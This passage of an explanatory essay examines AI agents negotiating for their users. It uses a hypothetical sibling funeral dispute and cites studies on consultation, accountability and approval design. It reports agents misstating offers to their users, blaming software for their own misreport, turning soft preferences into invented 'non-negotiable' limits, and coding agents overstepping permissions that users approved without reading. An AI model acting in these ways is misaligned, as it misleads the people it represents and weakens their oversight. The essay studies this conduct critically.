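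Pan and colleagues also tested two less active users. The passive user answered every question with a stock phrase such as "I'll leave it to you". The opening-only user talked normally before the bargaining began and was passive afterwards.

| User | Change in payout | Misbehaviour towards the user | Misbehaviour towards the other side |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Baseline | Cannot occur | 2.6% |
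| Passive | −0.3% | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Opening-only | +7.0% | 8.8% | 4.1% |
| Fully involved | +13.7% | 14.3% | 5.5% |

A good conversation at the start produced about half the gain. The passive user gained nothing but still faced more than half the misbehaviour. If Mara answers every question with "whatever you think", she may therefore be worse off than if her agent hadn't asked.

The misbehaviour had no measurable effect on payouts, so nobody could detect it by looking at the deals. Longer negotiations explained only about a third of the increase in misbehaviour towards the other side. Claude Haiku 4.5 misbehaved towards its user in half of its games, compared with 1.6 percent for GPT-5.6 Terra.

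The reason payouts rose is less clear. The agents without a user already knew their principal's preferences, and in a follow-up with four models, the gain was about the same when agents had both a user and a full description of the preferences. The user therefore seems to have helped by suggesting tactics and pressing for better terms. But this user was GPT-5.6 Terra, a strong model, so part of the gain may reflect bargaining advice from a second model, and a human user such as a grieving daughter might have less to add.

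### Deciding on the agent's word

When an agent escalates a dispute, its principal has to decide based on the agent's description of it. In one PRESENT game about dividing books, hats and a ball, the other side offered both hats and would keep everything else. The agent told its user that the offer was both hats and the ball, and the user told it to accept. When the agent asked for final consent, the software attached the exact terms. The agent had already worked out that it had made a mistake, but it blamed the system for the difference, and the user refused after reading the terms.

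The attached terms protected this user because the agent didn't write them. Mara would need the same protection. Suppose Tom offers to discuss a burial in the cemetery overlooking the lake, and her agent reports that he won't consider any burial. She might then ask the solicitor to decide, and so lose a settlement she would have welcomed. The software should therefore copy Tom's offer into the message word for word, along with the other contents of a good handover.

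In the follow-up, removing the final consent step cut misbehaviour towards the user from 13.4 to 4.3 percent of games and hardly changed the payouts. This is a weak argument for dropping consent, because agents misreport less when they have fewer occasions to report, and without that step a user who has already been misled loses the last chance to refuse.

Letting users read the whole negotiation didn't reduce the misbehaviour either, which stayed at 13.9 percent. That figure counts what agents told their users, not what the users believed, so the transcript may still have helped some users notice the misbehaviour. Mara could check a few lines of a transcript when a decision matters, but having an agent would save her little time if she had to read all of it.

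Consultation also made agents more likely to present a user's soft preference as a hard constraint. This happened in 17.4 percent of games, up from 2.9 percent. In one game, the user called a figure a target and warned the agent against turning it into a firm limit, but the agent told the other side that it was "non-negotiable". Such claims had little connection with better payouts.

Every term in these games could be traded, so none of the invented limits reflected a protected value. If Tom's agent talks to him about the Tuesday and then declares it non-negotiable, Mara's agent should ask for Tom's own confirmation before escalating the date as a matter of conscience. Otherwise, consulting one sibling could lead the agents to ask both a needless question.

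### How people bargain when their own side is watching

Psychologists found a similar hardening in human representatives decades ago. *Individualism-Collectivism and Accountability in Intergroup Negotiations* (Gelfand and Realo, 1999) reviews experiments in which representatives had to justify themselves to the people they represented, or depended on them for rewards. These representatives were more reluctant to concede (Klimoski and Ash, 1974), and their negotiations could take longer and end more unequally.

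One reason is that representatives tend to assume their own side wants them to be tough. In an experiment by Benton and Druckman, representatives without instructions bargained much like those told to compete. In another experiment, accountable representatives tended to divide resources by the rule they thought would please their group, even when a different rule would have helped it more. An agent trained to satisfy its user could plausibly make the same mistake.

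Being watched can be enough to make negotiators less cooperative. *From the Field to the Laboratory* (Putnam, Olekalns and colleagues) describes studies by Peter Carnevale in which negotiators made more threats and arguments when the people they represented could see them. Cooperation fell even when those people didn't hold them accountable for the settlement. The passive user in PRESENT had a similar effect, although the causes may differ. A person may fear losing face or a job, while Pan and colleagues could not explain why their agents' behavior changed.

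A group's norms can also make its representative more willing to bargain unethically, according to research by Aaldering and others that Pan and colleagues cite.

Accountability doesn't always do harm. Ben-Yoav and Pruitt called it a "two-edged sword" in 1984 because a representative who resists giving in may keep looking for a deal that is better for both sides, if the two negotiators also expect to cooperate later. Gelfand and Realo's studies of students in the United States and Estonia suggest that accountability pushes people towards whatever their culture considers proper. It encouraged cooperation among people who put their group ahead of themselves.

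A principal can therefore help by saying what kind of bargaining she wants. *Constituent's Bargaining Orientation and Intergroup Negotiations* (1974) reports that representatives competed less when at least one of them was under pressure from their own side to cooperate. But Aaldering and Kopelman (2022), in *Dovish and Hawkish Influence in Distributive and Integrative Negotiations*, found that representatives of cooperative groups did well against each other and worse against representatives of competitive groups. Mara and Tom would do best to both tell their agents to cooperate, and to let each other know that they have done so.

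### The case for exploring in private

Several researchers Gelfand and Realo cite advise representatives to avoid being evaluated while they negotiate, because accountability creates pressure. De Dreu (2014) also recommends low-pressure settings, which he argues make it easier to find agreements that benefit both sides.

The siblings' agents could apply this advice by discussing possible arrangements without reporting each one. They might consider a coach for the cousins, a later reception, or the cemetery by the lake, but nothing would be binding until the siblings approved it. If Tom's agent mentions a burial, Mara's agent must not treat it as a concession. PRESENT offers some indirect support for this approach, since having a user did not significantly improve results in the games that depended most on finding good trades.

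Agents working in private can gradually reinterpret what their principals asked for, so they should keep a record that the siblings can read afterwards, even though knowing about the record may bring back some of the pressure that privacy relieves. An experiment by Roloff and Campion suggests that this pressure is hard to remove entirely. Giving accountable negotiators authority to reach agreements reduced deadlocks, but they still deadlocked more often than negotiators who were not accountable to anyone.

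What the agent has to account for also matters. *Outcome and Process Accountability in Negotiation* (Simões, 2011) notes that negotiators who must answer for the outcome tend to compete and miss agreements with higher joint gains. Mara could ask her agent to account for how it bargained as well as the price it got. This would also give her some chance of finding misconduct that doesn't show up in the price.

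Privacy may help less when the disagreement is over principles. In *The influence of conflict of interest, value dissensus, and accountability*, 96 men representing two factions of a prisoner services committee had to divide $40,000 among four programmes. When they were highly accountable, conflicting interests strongly affected the division. When they were less accountable, that effect disappeared, but pairs with opposed ideologies found the talks more futile and saw compromise as closer to defeat. Excluding the siblings from the talks might help their agents agree on a payment for the Saturday, but it wouldn't make the disagreement over cremation easier to settle.

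### Advisers, coaches and delegates

PRESENT used simulated users, whereas *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) tested 243 real people, who traded coloured chips in groups of three. The game comes from *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Each colour is worth a different amount to each player, and only green chips have a value that everyone knows. If a blue chip is worth 20 cents to one player and 90 cents to another, both can gain if the first player trades it to the second for green chips.

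Everyone played three games, each with a different kind of AI help available:

- An adviser recommended a move, which the player could change.
- A coach commented on a move the player had already drafted.
- A delegate made the move itself, and the player couldn't veto it.

The same model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, powered all three, and players decided on each turn whether to use it.

Groups with access to a delegate achieved about 62 percent of the greatest possible gain, those with a coach about 56 percent, and those with an adviser about 54 percent. People who played without AI in an earlier study achieved 54 percent. The delegate's advantage was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help, so it is only suggestive.

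Players nonetheless preferred the adviser. When asked which they would choose for another game, 44 percent named the adviser, 19 percent the delegate, 15 percent the coach, and 21 percent no AI. Many of those who liked the adviser valued keeping control.

Players also used that control, although they sent the adviser's offer unchanged 70.6 percent of the time. Their edits tended to remove large, uneven trades that would have benefited both sides. The delegate made those trades, and players who received its offers gained too. Even players who didn't use the delegate seemed to do better in games where others could, but this result was also too uncertain to rely on.

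This does not necessarily contradict PRESENT, where an involved user raised payouts. PRESENT's gains came mostly from haggling, and its user was a strong model, whereas the chip game rewards finding trades and its players were ordinary people. Neither study clearly showed that human involvement helped the parties find trades that benefited them both.

Unless money is all people care about, the chip game doesn't show what they give up by intervening. Qian, Zhu and colleagues found that people tend to propose trades that look fair. A player who turns a profitable but lopsided trade into an even swap may be acting on that principle, but the swap still lowers their score. Mara's score would fall in the same way if she struck a cremation out of an otherwise excellent package. The researchers also assigned every chip its value, so the delegate started with everything it needed to know, an advantage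 Mara's agent doesn't have.

Zhu and colleagues suggest a compromise that they didn't test, a "veto window" in which the user can cancel what a delegate has done. Mara's agent might book the cousins' coach and give her until the evening to object. She would have to act only if something was wrong. But because her silence would count as consent, a veto window would be suitable for booking the coach but not for the cremation.

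### Approving without reading

The best evidence on what happens when agents ask too often comes from programming, where agents need permission to run commands or change files. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with agents and users' files, and finds that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, the actions were approved automatically. Some users had turned on "YOLO mode", which allows everything, because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of requests in a session.

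In 31 cases, the request gave the user too little information. It might show a routine-looking command that started a script, but not what the script would do. A person can read such a request carefully and still not know what they are approving. Mara would have the same problem if she were asked "Confirm the standard package?" and the funeral home's standard package included cremation.

Frequent approval is also poor evidence of trust. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, people may keep approving because they are tired or under pressure to deliver. This matters if an agent uses past approvals to infer how much freedom its principal wants to give it. After thirty quick approvals from Mara, her agent could conclude that she is happy for it to decide, when she was just too exhausted to read the requests. The escalation threshold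 also leaves out the effect of each request on how carefully she reads the next.

Most current remedies for constant permission requests give up some of the user's control. Some products let a user approve a type of action for a whole session, which means fewer questions but may allow things the user didn't foresee. Others have a second language model review each action. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that this is often the only alternative to constant requests that commercial agents offer, and that users may have little or no control over the reviewer. On a benchmark cited in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), automated reviewers missed some oversteps when the instructions were ambiguous.

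A more promising approach is to match the scrutiny to the risk. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that blocks anything on a forbidden list, then approves anything on a low-risk list, and sends the rest to a person. The gate sorts actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they could do. Under Mara's mandate, the agent already may not arrange cremation, may order flowers, and must ask a person about a 200-dollar payment for the Saturday.

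How well such a gate works depends on its lists. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reviews ways of handling approvals and finds that only screening by risk could provide both security and few interruptions. But it found no product that used it, so there is little evidence of how well such screening works outside research.

Sorting by damage and reversibility would also miss some harms to a protected value. Suppose Tom's agent wants to offer Mara 5,000 dollars for her consent to a cremation. Tom can withdraw the offer at any time and pays nothing if she refuses, so the gate might let it through as low-risk. Yet an offer like this angered the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues surveyed, and Tom couldn't take back the insult. The forbidden list therefore has to cover proposals as well as agreements, and Tom's agent can't write the part on proposals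 until Mara has told it which offers would offend her.
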